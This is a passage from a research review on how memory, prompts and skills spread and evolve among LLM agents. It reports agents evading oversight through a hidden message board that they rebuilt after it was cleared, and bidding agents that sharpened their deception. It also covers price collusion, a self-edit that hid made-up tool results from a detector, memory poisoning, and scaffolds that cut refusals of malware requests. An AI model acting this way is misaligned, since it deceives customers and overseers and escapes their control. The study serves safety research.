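| Knowledge (MEMORY.md) | 96.7% | 74.4% | 80.4% |
| Identity (instruction files and USER.md) | 84.1% | 64.3% | 80.4% |
| Capability (skills) | 100% | 68.3% | 68.3% |

The last column applies to clones. Some of the original agents refused to save the corrupted entry, but a clone starts with it already saved. The difference is largest for identity files, where refusals had prevented the most harm. Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model, took the harmful action in 10% of uncorrupted tests and in 55% to 61% of tests with a corrupted entry in place.

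The researchers wrote these entries to cause harm, so an honest mistake would probably do less. They also tested the corrupted agents themselves and made no clones. (Telling the agent to guard its files kept out most of the corrupted entries, but it kept out most legitimate updates too.)

A model can also write the harmful entry itself. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gave one session a harmful goal in its system prompt, then tested whether a later session acted on what the first had saved. Across ten models, the later session did so in 58% of runs. The rate was 18% when the first session's prompt described harmful values but no goal, so the model had to work one out itself.

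### Sharing between running agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents running on the same model searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They had the same prompt and shared a forum where they could coordinate and review one another's findings. Over time they built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of search. Since their weights and prompt were the same, the differences had to come from what each agent had done and read, and from chance.

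With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately found 21. But the group used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of the flaws it found were in code outside the area assigned to the separate agents. Within that area, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The forum let the agents divide up the work, but the experiment is weak evidence that reading one another's findings made them better at finding flaws.

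Agents can also seem to have copied each other when they haven't. In an early version of a game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic's explanation is that the same model tends to do the same thing in the same situation. A shared habit is evidence of transmission only if it is more common among agents that can read each other's work than among identical agents that can't.

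Agents may need very little contact to influence each other. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents set prices for goods that cost each agent the same amount. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

Important facts can also fail to spread. In another experiment, groups of four had to choose between two options. The evidence they all shared pointed to the wrong one, while facts known only to individual agents pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly, but groups of most models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. (Groups of Mythos 5, the strongest model, managed about 85%.)

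When a group changes an agent's answer, the change may not last. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026), GPT-5's rate of errors caused by group influence was 31.03% in the short term but 1.67% in long-term memory.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind Viruses* that retelling makes copying less accurate, using chains of agents modelled on OpenClaw. The first agent had an idea in its SOUL.md and exchanged messages with a second agent, after which the session ended and the context was lost. The idea could spread further only if the second agent had written it into its own files. The second agent then met a third, and so on for up to ten steps.

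In some chains, agents kept passing a text on at the same rate while its content changed. A text that asked agents to take a stand on AI rights became a promise to treat the next mind as real. Another, about agents' dependence on American technology, became one about x86 and Linux, the kind of system the agents ran on. The content lasted better when agents copied the text word for word.

The researchers had bred these texts to spread, so the rates are weak evidence of how ordinary notes spread. Harmful ideas spread less than harmless ones, and a short warning in the system prompt stopped nearly all of the spread.

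### When does a note keep spreading?

Let R be the average number of other agents that pick up a note from each agent that has it, before the note is deleted. If R is below 1, each round of sharing produces fewer new carriers than the last, and the note dies out. If R is above 1, it can keep spreading. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, adapt this rule from the study of epidemics:

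R = d × q

Here d is the number of agents that a carrier passes the note to before it loses it, and q is the chance that each of them adopts it. (In their model, adopting means continuing an unsafe course of action, but the arithmetic is the same for saving a note.)

Suppose the invoice agent sends its archiving rule to two other agents a week and deletes the rule after four weeks, and one recipient in ten saves it. Then d is 8 and q is 0.1, so R is 0.8. The rule reaches an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first, before it disappears.

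Now suppose the agents use a shared store instead. Half of the agents that save the rule also post it there, and 40 other agents read each post before someone deletes it. One reader in ten still saves the rule:

R = 0.5 × 40 × 0.1 = 2

The average number of new carriers now doubles each round until most readers already have the rule, even though the agents are no more receptive than before. If readers decide independently, a rule that starts with one agent still dies out early about 60% of the time, mainly because half the carriers never post it.

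A shared store also makes deleting the rule from carriers less effective. With private messages, deleting it from a carrier after two weeks instead of four would halve R to 0.4. But in a shared store, the carrier's earlier posts remain, and an agent that has lost the rule can read it there again. Deleting each post after ten readers would work, since it would cut R to 0.5. In a public skill registry, where an entry may stay up for years, 4,000 readers would keep R at 2 even if only one in a thousand saved the rule.

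For harmful behaviour, q can be much higher than an agent's ordinary conduct suggests. Wu and colleagues tested four set-ups on 20 tasks each. With normal instructions, the agents did something harmful in 0% to 5% of tasks. When told to continue another model's half-finished harmful work, they did something harmful in 40% to 95%. This is an extreme test, because the agents received the work as their own recent history, while a note in a store is easier to ignore. But *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that agents tend to trust a shared store, so bad entries can spread faster than checks on individual agents can contain them.

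Agents may also find a shared channel that nobody intended them to have. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests attacked the company Hugging Face and used an internal software package service as a hidden message board. Wu and colleagues cite an outside investigation that counted about 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) argues that the agents were no longer starting each run from scratch, because messages and techniques remained on the service between runs.

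Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that some agents used methods others had posted on the board, and some reasoned that they should carry on because their peers were doing it. OpenAI once cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again. But Anderson cautions that an agent probably wouldn't have found the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The messages may therefore have changed the agents' behaviour less than one would infer from the numbers.

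### Text that people carry between models

Learned state can spread between agents that have no connection to each other if people copy it. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each user has an assistant with a private memory, and corrupted state moves between assistants only in files that the users make and share.

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, documented Reddit users who believed they had "awakened" a persona in a chatbot, usually ChatGPT 4o. The personas wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own awareness, and the users posted this writing on Reddit.

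Many users also shared text meant to bring out such personas elsewhere. A "seed" was a short prompt for producing a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. A "spore" was a fuller record of one persona. Users could load it into a new chat or another company's model, and the chatbot often suggested doing so.

Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half of them produced the expected kind of persona. One commenter reported that a single text had recreated the same persona on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, though reasoning models soon dropped it. Messages written in emoji and alchemical symbols conveyed much less information. When several models translated one of these messages, they agreed only on its broad themes.

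In the comments, Lopez reported 115 recorded cases and guessed that the true number was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. The cases came from a search of public posts for this kind of behaviour, so they are a poor guide to what is typical.

One commenter objected that the users' beliefs explain the spread, since someone who thinks a persona is a mind in distress has an ordinary, if mistaken, reason to help it. Another said the chatbot reflects and amplifies its user's ideas. These are good objections to the word "parasitic", but they don't rule out replication. Like the test-tube RNA that Lewontin described, a text can evolve even if something else has to copy it. The users' beliefs still help predict which texts they will paste.

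More seriously, many of the personas may never have been copied. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases. One reason is that users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts. ChatGPT 4o also seemed to produce these personas without a seed. The similarity seems to come from the model, as it did with the 18 identical branch names. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that themes of consciousness and resonance kept appearing in the texts they bred, largely regardless of the idea each text was meant to spread.

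The timing also suggests that the model mattered. Activity declined noticeably in August 2025, when OpenAI briefly retired 4o, although the seeds and spores were still online and worked to some extent on other models. To show replication, someone would have to trace individual texts from one user to the next and count how many new copies each produced.

*Persona Parasitology* accepts the comparison with parasites but argues that the pattern of text is what replicates, and that the persona is a symptom. A friendly persona could therefore belong to a pattern that spreads aggressively. The essay also concedes that these patterns can mix freely, which makes their ancestry hard to trace, and that the models they depend on are replaced within months. It predicts that patterns will diverge into versions suited to long private relationships and versions suited to public posting. If the personas still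 looked much the same in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection.

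## Does selection act on inherited prompts, and who does the selecting?

Selection requires that some prompts be copied more than others because of what they make agents do. A rule that reaches hundreds of agents only because somebody posted it where they all read does not meet this requirement. In October 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues tested for selection in a simulated market whose agents differed only in their system prompts.

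### Twenty calculators that could go bankrupt

Each run of the market had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents' only tool submitted their answer, and the researchers turned off extended thinking, so any working had to appear in the ordinary output. To start a run, Claude wrote 20 variations on a two-sentence prompt about an arithmetic-answering service.

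Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One version of the market deducted 500 for a wrong answer, while the other had no penalty for mistakes but charged 1 unit per token of output. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and Claude rewrote that survivor's prompt "with variation".

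The agents and the model that did the rewriting received no description of the market's payment rules. The agents also had no memory and received no feedback on whether their answers were right, so none of them could have planned how to stay in the market.

Agents in both markets were under severe pressure from the start. On average, they got 37% of the first sums right. At that rate, an agent in the market with fines would lose about 215 units a round (0.63 × 400 on wrong answers, less 0.37 × 100 on right ones) and go bankrupt in about five rounds. It needed to get 80% right to break even. In the market with token charges, the average agent used 309 tokens at first, so it lost 209 units a round.

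| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer | Agents replaced per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 0.74 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.99 |
| Neutral (no payments) | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 2 |

Each figure is an average over ten runs. The prompts are in plain English, so anyone can read how the populations diverged. Late prompts included "Double-check your calculations" in the market with fines and "Silence is mandatory" in the market with token charges. Even the agents told to be silent hadn't finished adapting, since an agent that uses 160 tokens still loses 60 units a round.

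### How much of the change was selection?

The neutral condition in the table measures the transmission bias in the Price equation, which here is the change from rewriting alone. It had no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen survivors.

Accuracy in the neutral condition still rose by 29 points. With only ten runs, neither that rise (p = 0.117) nor the rise in token use (p = 0.129) is statistically significant. But both would be expected if Claude tends to make a prompt more elaborate each time it rewrites it, and Pilgrim and colleagues don't rule that out.

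They therefore compared each market's last round with the neutral condition's last round. With fines, accuracy finished 27 points higher than in the neutral condition (p = 0.041), but the difference of 60 tokens could be chance (p = 0.212). With token charges, accuracy finished 57 points lower and agents used 223 fewer tokens, both clear differences. So selection explains three of the four shifts, but it may not explain the longer answers in the market with fines.

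Rewriting probably produced less than half of the 57-point rise in the market with fines. The neutral condition replaced nearly three times as many agents per round, so Claude had rewritten its prompts more often by the end. The market with token charges is stronger evidence for selection, because any effect of rewriting there seems to have been in the opposite direction.

By the last round, the neutral populations also descended from more of their founders, an average of 6.7 out of 20, compared with 5.1 in the market with fines and 1.3 in the market with token charges. In 8 of the 10 runs with token charges, every surviving agent descended from the same founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. Turnover can't explain this, because it was almost the same in the two conditions. However, only the top five agents in the markets could become parents, while any agent could in the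 neutral condition. Restricting parents to the top five would narrow the ancestry somewhat even if profits were pure luck.

### The trait that nobody priced

The market with token charges didn't reward or punish accuracy, yet accuracy collapsed because it was linked to token use. Across all 1,751 agents, average accuracy and average token use had a correlation of 0.82, and the correlation was nearly as high within each condition. A model that writes out the steps of a long multiplication uses more tokens and is more likely to get the right answer. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits, because selection on one also changes the other.

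A little algebra shows how this works. Suppose the number of copies an agent leaves, w, falls in a straight line as its token use, t, rises:

w = a − bt

Accuracy, y, doesn't appear in this formula. But the selection term for accuracy is

Cov(w, y) = −b × Cov(t, y)

If accurate agents use more tokens, Cov(t, y) is positive, so selection lowers accuracy even though nobody was looking at it.

The same thing could happen with a trait that matters for safety. Suppose a firm runs twenty invoice agents and clones the ones that process the most invoices per hour. An agent that stops to ask before deleting a file is slower, so this selection could produce agents that ask less often, even if the firm never decided it wanted that. The size of the effect would depend on how closely speed and asking are linked in that particular model, which nobody can determine from the firm's cloning rule.

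This correlation comes from the model, since it was about as strong in the neutral condition as in the markets. A different model might do the sums in fewer steps and lose less accuracy. Pilgrim and colleagues used only one model and one kind of task, and they ran a pilot to choose the rewriting prompt, the population size and the number of rounds. Their agents never traded or talked to each other, and no market priced both accuracy and tokens. Real customers would also notice a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten, so the experiment is a better guide to work that customers can't or don't check.

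### Cooperation, deception and price-fixing

Other researchers have changed agents' prompts under competition, but much of that work involves no selection between agents.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) used selection. Agents started with 10 units each and met in random pairs. One agent gave up some of its units and the other received double that amount, so the population grew richer if everyone gave, but each agent could gain by keeping its own units and accepting what others gave. The best-performing half survived into the next generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Vallinder and Hughes ran each game twice so that every agent was the recipient in the final round once. Otherwise, the luck of the pairing would have affected who survived.

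Pilgrim and colleagues report that in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, cooperation rose over ten generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and didn't reliably rise with Gemini 1.5. The same survival rule led to opposite outcomes, so the differences between these old models are more informative than any one result. The agents also knew that only half would survive, so they could plan for it. Without a neutral condition, Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule out that the rewriting of strategies, rather than selection, had caused the changes.

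In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents became more deceptive through self-editing alone. Pairs of agents bid for contracts. Each bidder knew its own abilities, costs and limits, while the client saw only what the bidders claimed. An auditing model that could see everything counted the false claims. After one session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once. In the setting that allowed deception, the share of contracts won by Alibaba's Qwen3-Max rose from 12% to 56%, and the number of false claims per session also rose.

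Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy". The term normally means a strategy that rare alternatives can't displace once it is common, and testing for one requires a population in which strategies reproduce at different rates. Here each set of instructions had exactly one successor, so the experiment doesn't test whether deceptive agents would spread. Before any rewriting, and without permission to deceive, the agents already told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of single-round sessions. The experiment is good evidence that an agent which edits its own instructions to win can make its lies more effective.

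In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), one model wrote the prompt shared by two competing agents. The agents set prices for rival products and could see each other's prices, but not each other's costs or profits. After each round of markets, the prompt-writing model read both sellers' complete records and revised the prompt. Tian forbade it to use the prompt for secret messages.

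The agents charged above the competitive price even before the first revision. Three revisions left total profit about the same but made prices steadier, and they brought each seller's profit closer to what it would earn under a joint monopoly (p = 0.03). The final prompt, which included advice such as keeping a stable discount relative to the rival, also worked in markets that the search had not used. The collusion could improve without one prompt beating another, much as two shops could coordinate by hiring the same pricing consultant.

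| Experiment | How prompts changed | Selection between agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | A model rewrote profitable agents' prompts without knowing the rules | Yes, with a neutral condition for comparison |
| Vallinder and Hughes | New agents wrote strategies using survivors' advice | Yes, but with no neutral condition |
| Ying and colleagues | Each agent rewrote its own instructions after a session | No |
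| Tian | One model rewrote a prompt shared by both agents | No |

Selection and deception have therefore appeared in separate experiments. A firm that cloned whichever bidding agent won the most contracts would combine the two, and these results give it some reason to worry that the clones would inherit deceptive behavior.

### Are agents bred, or do they evolve?

In the arithmetic market, a program selected which agents became parents, but people wrote the program. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether that makes the process breeding or evolution.

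The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks started the debate over this question in 2023, when he argued that AI systems competing in a market will meet Lewontin's conditions, and that natural selection will then favour systems that protect themselves, gather resources and seek dominance. This could happen quickly because AI generations can be short.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet breeders have often selected them for meekness and obedience, and have killed or refused to breed from the ones that bite. Boudry and Friederich argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. AI systems are domesticated if people decide which ones get copied, but feral if they copy themselves without supervision, and the comparison with wild animals then becomes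 apt. Domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe, they add, because an army could breed AI systems to be lethal, much as people have bred fighting dogs.

They also list ways in which AI development is less Darwinian than biological evolution. Designers make large changes on purpose, whereas mutations are mostly small and undirected. Ideas pass between competitors as well as from parent to offspring, which makes descent harder to trace. Both points apply strongly to agents' saved state, where a skill can come from an unrelated source and a model can rewrite a whole file at once. These differences make change harder to predict from biology, but not slower.

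Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, April 2026). In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They expect ecosystems to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, because even very simple digital organisms have evolved these.

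They are much less reassured by breeding than Boudry and Friederich are. Animal breeders selected for traits, such as milk yield, that didn't affect how well they could control the animals. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and the trio are concerned that more intelligent systems will be better able to deceive people and escape control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

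Boudry answered in the same journal in July with a letter that condenses a longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* In the essay, Boudry cites chess programs, which developers have selected for playing strength for decades. The programs now easily beat every human player without having become any harder to control. They are a fair counterexample to a general law, but a chess program can't edit files, send email or rewrite its own instructions, so the example is weak evidence about agents that can.

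The market experiment is more relevant. It meets both sides' definitions of a breeder scenario, yet it produced a population that nobody wanted, which supports Müller and colleagues' general warning about correlated traits. But the traits were brevity and accuracy, which researchers already knew were connected, and the experiment provides no evidence on whether capable agents are less controllable.

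Researchers also disagree about what happens when nobody is in overall charge. Users, hobbyists and competitors can all easily copy and modify agent templates, and Müller and colleagues, in a passage that Boudry quotes, think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Even if an AI company selects for docility, platforms downstream may select for engagement or for getting past filters. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without a central plan, and that varied tastes make it less likely that all lines will converge on one dangerous type. If someone breeds agents for a bad purpose, he attributes the harm to that person's intentions.

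This reply works best when the selectors want different things. In the arithmetic market, every selector in effect wanted cheap answers, and the population converged on one founder's descendants. Most companies that use AI agents have a similar preference, because they would like to spend less on tokens.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people can evaluate a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders always worked this way, since until recently they knew nothing about their dogs' genes.

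A system can hide something without any motive, as happened when an edit to a Darwin Gödel Machine agent hid the agent's made-up tool results from the detector. This is an objection to an earlier argument from Boudry and Friederich that an AI system would hide its selfishness from its selectors only if it were already selfish, so selection can't be what made it selfish.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, work out when people can successfully select for helpful AI systems. Copies of a system that share weights and infrastructure can all fail at once, and people then decide which ones to restore. Suppose a lineage that only looks after itself doubles in a normal year, while one that spends effort on helping people grows by 80%. Every second year brings a shared failure, after which people restore 60% of the helpful copies and 10% of the others. Over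 two years the helpful lineage grows to 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08 times its original size, while the selfish one shrinks to 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 times its original size.

If people can't tell the two apart and restore 35% of each, the factors in this illustration become 0.63 and 0.70, and the selfish lineage does better. Lo and Zhao also find that penalties favour real compliance only within a certain range. Weak penalties don't deter bad behaviour, and very strong ones make it worthwhile to look compliant or evade control. The model is purely theoretical, but it partly supports both sides. Human choice can favour helpful systems, provided people judge them accurately and the systems still depend on people.

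*Reply to Boudry* cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by breaking into vulnerable machines. It concedes that this isn't yet a result of evolution, but argues that it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario. It also appeals to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no reason to delay action against a grave threat. Boudry objects that precaution has downsides too, citing the opposition to nuclear power, but supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides are closer in practice than their rhetoric suggests.

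In their 2026 *Philosophy of Science* article "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous", Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao reject a premise that much of this debate shares. The arithmetic market is a small example of harm without selfishness. An agent that gives quick wrong answers is bad for its customers, but it isn't protecting itself or seeking power. It is in the market because its prompt was cheap to run.

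### Who approves what an agent keeps?

Most of this argument is about whole AI systems, whose developers decide what to release. Saved state is different because many people and programs can write it. One party can also approve a change while another controls whether it is copied, so it helps to consider approval and copying separately.

| Event | Who decides? | Can one version gain more copies than another? |
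|---|---|---|
| A developer releases new scaffold code | The developer | Yes |
| An owner clones a workspace | The owner, who may not have read all of it | Yes |
| A user installs a skill from a registry | The user | Yes |
| A user pastes a "seed" prompt into another chatbot | The user, sometimes at the chatbot's suggestion | Yes |
| An agent saves a note or edits AGENTS.md | The agent | No, unless someone copies the file |
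| A background process promotes daily notes into MEMORY.md | A program | Only among the notes |
| OpenClaw saves a learned skill on default settings | The agent or a background review | No, unless someone copies the skill |
| An evolutionary search adds a child to its archive | An automated test that people designed | Yes |
| An agent adopts a method from a shared message board | The agent that reads it | Yes |

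People make most of the decisions about copying, but agents and programs write much of what gets copied. An owner who clones her best invoice agent selects it for its work on invoices. The clone also gets all two hundred notes in the agent's memory store, which she may never have read. Boudry and Friederich mention that Darwin called breeding without a deliberate aim "unconscious selection", and the term fits this case well. The agent is domesticated by their test because the owner controls its reproduction, but she has approved only a small part of what it passes on.

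A useless note can also spread this way if it happens to be in a good agent's folder and is copied with the rest, much as a gene can spread because it is close to a useful one on the same chromosome. The link between two such notes comes only from their shared history in a folder, so an owner can break it by copying one without the other. Correlated traits, by contrast, come from the model, so every agent that uses the model has them.

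Self-written memory is mostly a source of unapproved variation. It isn't an ecosystem scenario by itself, because an agent that edits its own files has only one successor. Automated archives do select among variants, and nobody approves each child, but people still choose the test. Boudry therefore counts the Darwin Gödel Machine as breeding, whereas Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. The shared message board that OpenAI's agents made for themselves comes closest to an ecosystem, because no person approved the messages or their spread.

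Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because successful deception doesn't affect how many copies it leaves. That may well be true of the frozen weights, but the argument is less convincing for a prompt or a memory store, because owners can and do copy agents that get results. If a bidding agent wins contracts by exaggerating, and its firm clones it because it wins, the instructions that led it to exaggerate are copied too, whether or not the agent has any stake in deceiving.

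Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest a more practical way to classify such systems, by checking for five properties: the ability to start new copies autonomously, saved state that persists and is heritable, a means of varying it, pressure that favours certain variants, and access to an environment such as a browser or cloud account. An OpenClaw agent has heritable files, ways to change them and access to the outside world. Its sub-agents are temporary, so a person usually has to make a lasting copy. The selection pressure depends on what its owner and other users choose to copy.

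### What evidence would favour each side?

Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of the agents' prompts, memory states and tools. These records would help to regulate the agents and to settle the dispute. An investigator could use them to examine who made each lasting copy and what they knew about it, and whether some versions had left more copies than others.

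The case for domestication would be stronger if nearly every copy traced back to a person's decision, if the traits that spread were ones people had asked for, and if unwanted traits declined once people noticed them. Boudry thinks this decline already happens with models, because AI companies retrain them when they behave deceptively. The equivalent for saved state would be owners finding a bad rule and deleting it from all the copies, without the rule returning later.

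The ecosystem view would be stronger if versions multiplied without anybody choosing them, especially if they did so because they were hard to find or delete. By Boudry's demanding standard for a Darwinian account of deception, deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and their deceptiveness would have to be inherited and help them get copied. No experiment described here meets that standard. OpenAI's agents set up their message board again after the company cleared it, but nobody has shown that some methods on it spread at the expense of others because they survived the clearing.

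Better evidence might come from systems built to test the idea. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) study Spore.fun, a live experiment in which "sovereign" agents evolve on a blockchain. They point out that earlier digital worlds, which were closed off from their surroundings, typically produced little that was new after an initial burst. The ecosystem view would be strengthened if a population of agents kept changing in an open environment with nobody choosing which ones to copy, and weakened if the population stalled or depended on people to keep it going.

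Field studies would also need something like the neutral condition. An investigator could add harmless marker sentences to some agents' notes and count how often the markers appear in later copies. If a rule such as "never report a failed payment" spread no faster than the markers, it probably spread by chance or along with other notes. If it spread much faster, the investigator could check whether people or agents were choosing it, or whether a model was adding it when it rewrote files.

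A record showing that people approved every copy in a lineage may not be enough to detect unintended breeding, because selecting for one trait can also select for others correlated with it. A researcher could test for this by taking many agents with the same frozen model but different files, and measuring how much work they finish and how reliably they ask permission or accept correction. If the two were unrelated, owners could select for productivity without making their agents harder to control. If they had a strong negative correlation, owners who selected only for productivity would also be breeding less controllable agents.

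## Does accumulated experience weaken a frozen model's safety behaviour?

An agent can become less careful even if no one selects for carelessness. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to check before doing something irreversible. Freezing the weights preserves that training, but the memories an agent adds to its prompt can also affect whether it refuses.

### Fifty bug reports and a request for malware

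Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* with SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts. They ran it for three rounds on 50 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, using a frozen Qwen3-Coder-480B model. They then asked the same model for 160 pieces of malicious code, such as viruses and ransomware, with and without the saved strategies in its prompt.

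The model refused 159 of the requests (99.4%) without the strategies and 87 (54.4%) with them. Its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that it carried out, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. (In the remaining quarter of cases it neither refused nor produced what the user wanted.)

The strategies came from ordinary software repairs and raised the agent's success on the 50 bug reports from 46% to 60%, so an owner would have good reason to keep and copy them.

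But the comparison changed the instructions as well as the memory. Without memory, the standing instruction was a single sentence calling the model a helpful coding assistant. With memory, the prompt also told the model to use its strategies to complete the current task. That instruction may account for some of the drop, and the researchers didn't test the same wording with neutral text in place of the strategies. They did find a similar drop with another model, Qwen2.5-72B, and another memory system, where refusals fell from 46.3% to 11.9%.

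### A refund that earned a good rating

Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, with Qwen2.5-72B playing both the agent and its customers. After each round, the customer's rating went into the agent's memory. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten queries.

The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much worse. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

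The timing fits this explanation, but deleting that one memory and repeating the test would have been a better check. The test also had only ten queries, so each one moves the result by 10 percentage points. The customers may have been unusual too. The researchers published rating instructions only for the sale of a drone, and these tell the customer to give a high score only if the agent lies about it.

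In a more controlled version, the researchers wrote the memories by hand. They made 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with three past successes and three failures that made a bad shortcut look effective. None of the seven models did anything unsafe without the memories. With them, in one run of all 40 cases, GPT-5 gave 14 unsafe responses and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 39. One agent issued a refund when asked about the exchange policy. Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing.

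Agents sometimes disregarded the memories when the danger was obvious. Claude Sonnet 4 failed all ten customer service cases but none of the finance cases, one of which involved stealing from a grandmother's retirement account. Human judges disagreed with the AI judge on at most two of the 40 cases for any model, so the scoring seems sound. But the cases were built to mislead agents, so they can't show how often ordinary experience would mislead them.

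### Tools and workflows

The study's tool experiment used 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive file and could save the code as a tool. It then had to unpack an archive that might contain a malicious file path. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o.

In about half of these failures (34.5% of all cases), the saved tool had a security flaw. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely. The experiment had no comparison group of agents that wrote new code for the second task, so it doesn't show that saving tools made the agents less safe.

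Agents were also poor at spotting danger in other people's code. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The best model, Qwen3-235B, refused only 7.3% of the time. Its refusal rate rose to 69.0% when it was asked to assess safety first.

A workflow is the sequence of model calls that a scaffold makes to complete a task. The researchers used a search method called AFlow to improve a workflow for programming exercises, starting from a single call to Qwen2.5-72B. After 20 iterations, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. But on the 160 requests for malicious code, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and attack success rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

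The new workflow looked harmless. It made three independent attempts and then had the model choose one, and the model tended to choose the most detailed. If the attempts were independent and the model always preferred an answer to a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048

That is 4.8%, close to the observed 5.6%, though the match is partly luck because attempts at the same request aren't independent. A scaffold can therefore make an agent much less likely to refuse without adding any text that encourages harm.

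### Seven models and only harmless experience

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested memory more broadly in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They used Agent Workflow Memory, which has a fixed store of routines, and ReasoningBank, which adds lessons as it works. All the experience came from harmless tasks. They then tested the agents on 100 harmful browser tasks (BrowserART), 657 risky web tasks (from Agent-SafetyBench) and 269 dangerous instructions in a simulated home (SafeAgentBench).

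The table gives attack success rates without and with Agent Workflow Memory.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% to 23% | 34.6% to 37.7% | 30.1% to 39.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37% to 50% | 56.9% to 63.6% | 21.2% to 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% to 61% | 39.7% to 42.5% | 24.5% to 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% to 53% | 45.9% to 51.1% | 25.3% to 28.6% |
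| Qwen3-32B | 62% to 76% | 51.8% to 54.2% | 20.1% to 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62% to 73% | 56.2% to 58.1% | 20.4% to 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% to 77% | 56.6% to 58.4% | 15.6% to 21.2% |

Claude's increase on BrowserART is only six tasks and could be due to chance, as could several of the smaller increases. Chance is a much less likely explanation for increases in all 21 comparisons. Still, most of these agents already did a large share of the harmful tasks without memory, and the increases are far smaller than the change in SE-Agent's refusals.

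With ReasoningBank, attack success rose early and never returned to its starting level. In the longest run, which lasted over 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's attack success rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%. Safety declined slowly, unlike the sudden change in the customer service agent.

### Why would harmless successes do this?

Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to execution bias. Harmless tasks rarely require refusal, so the lessons an agent saves from them are nearly all about how to complete tasks. When a harmful request arrives, the scaffold retrieves these lessons, which contain no advice on when to refuse.

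In one test, an agent was told to turn on a candle and put it in a cabinet. Its retrieved memories included advice to find and activate "key components" such as lighting. The agent cited this advice as a reason to light the candle first, then planned to put it in the cabinet.

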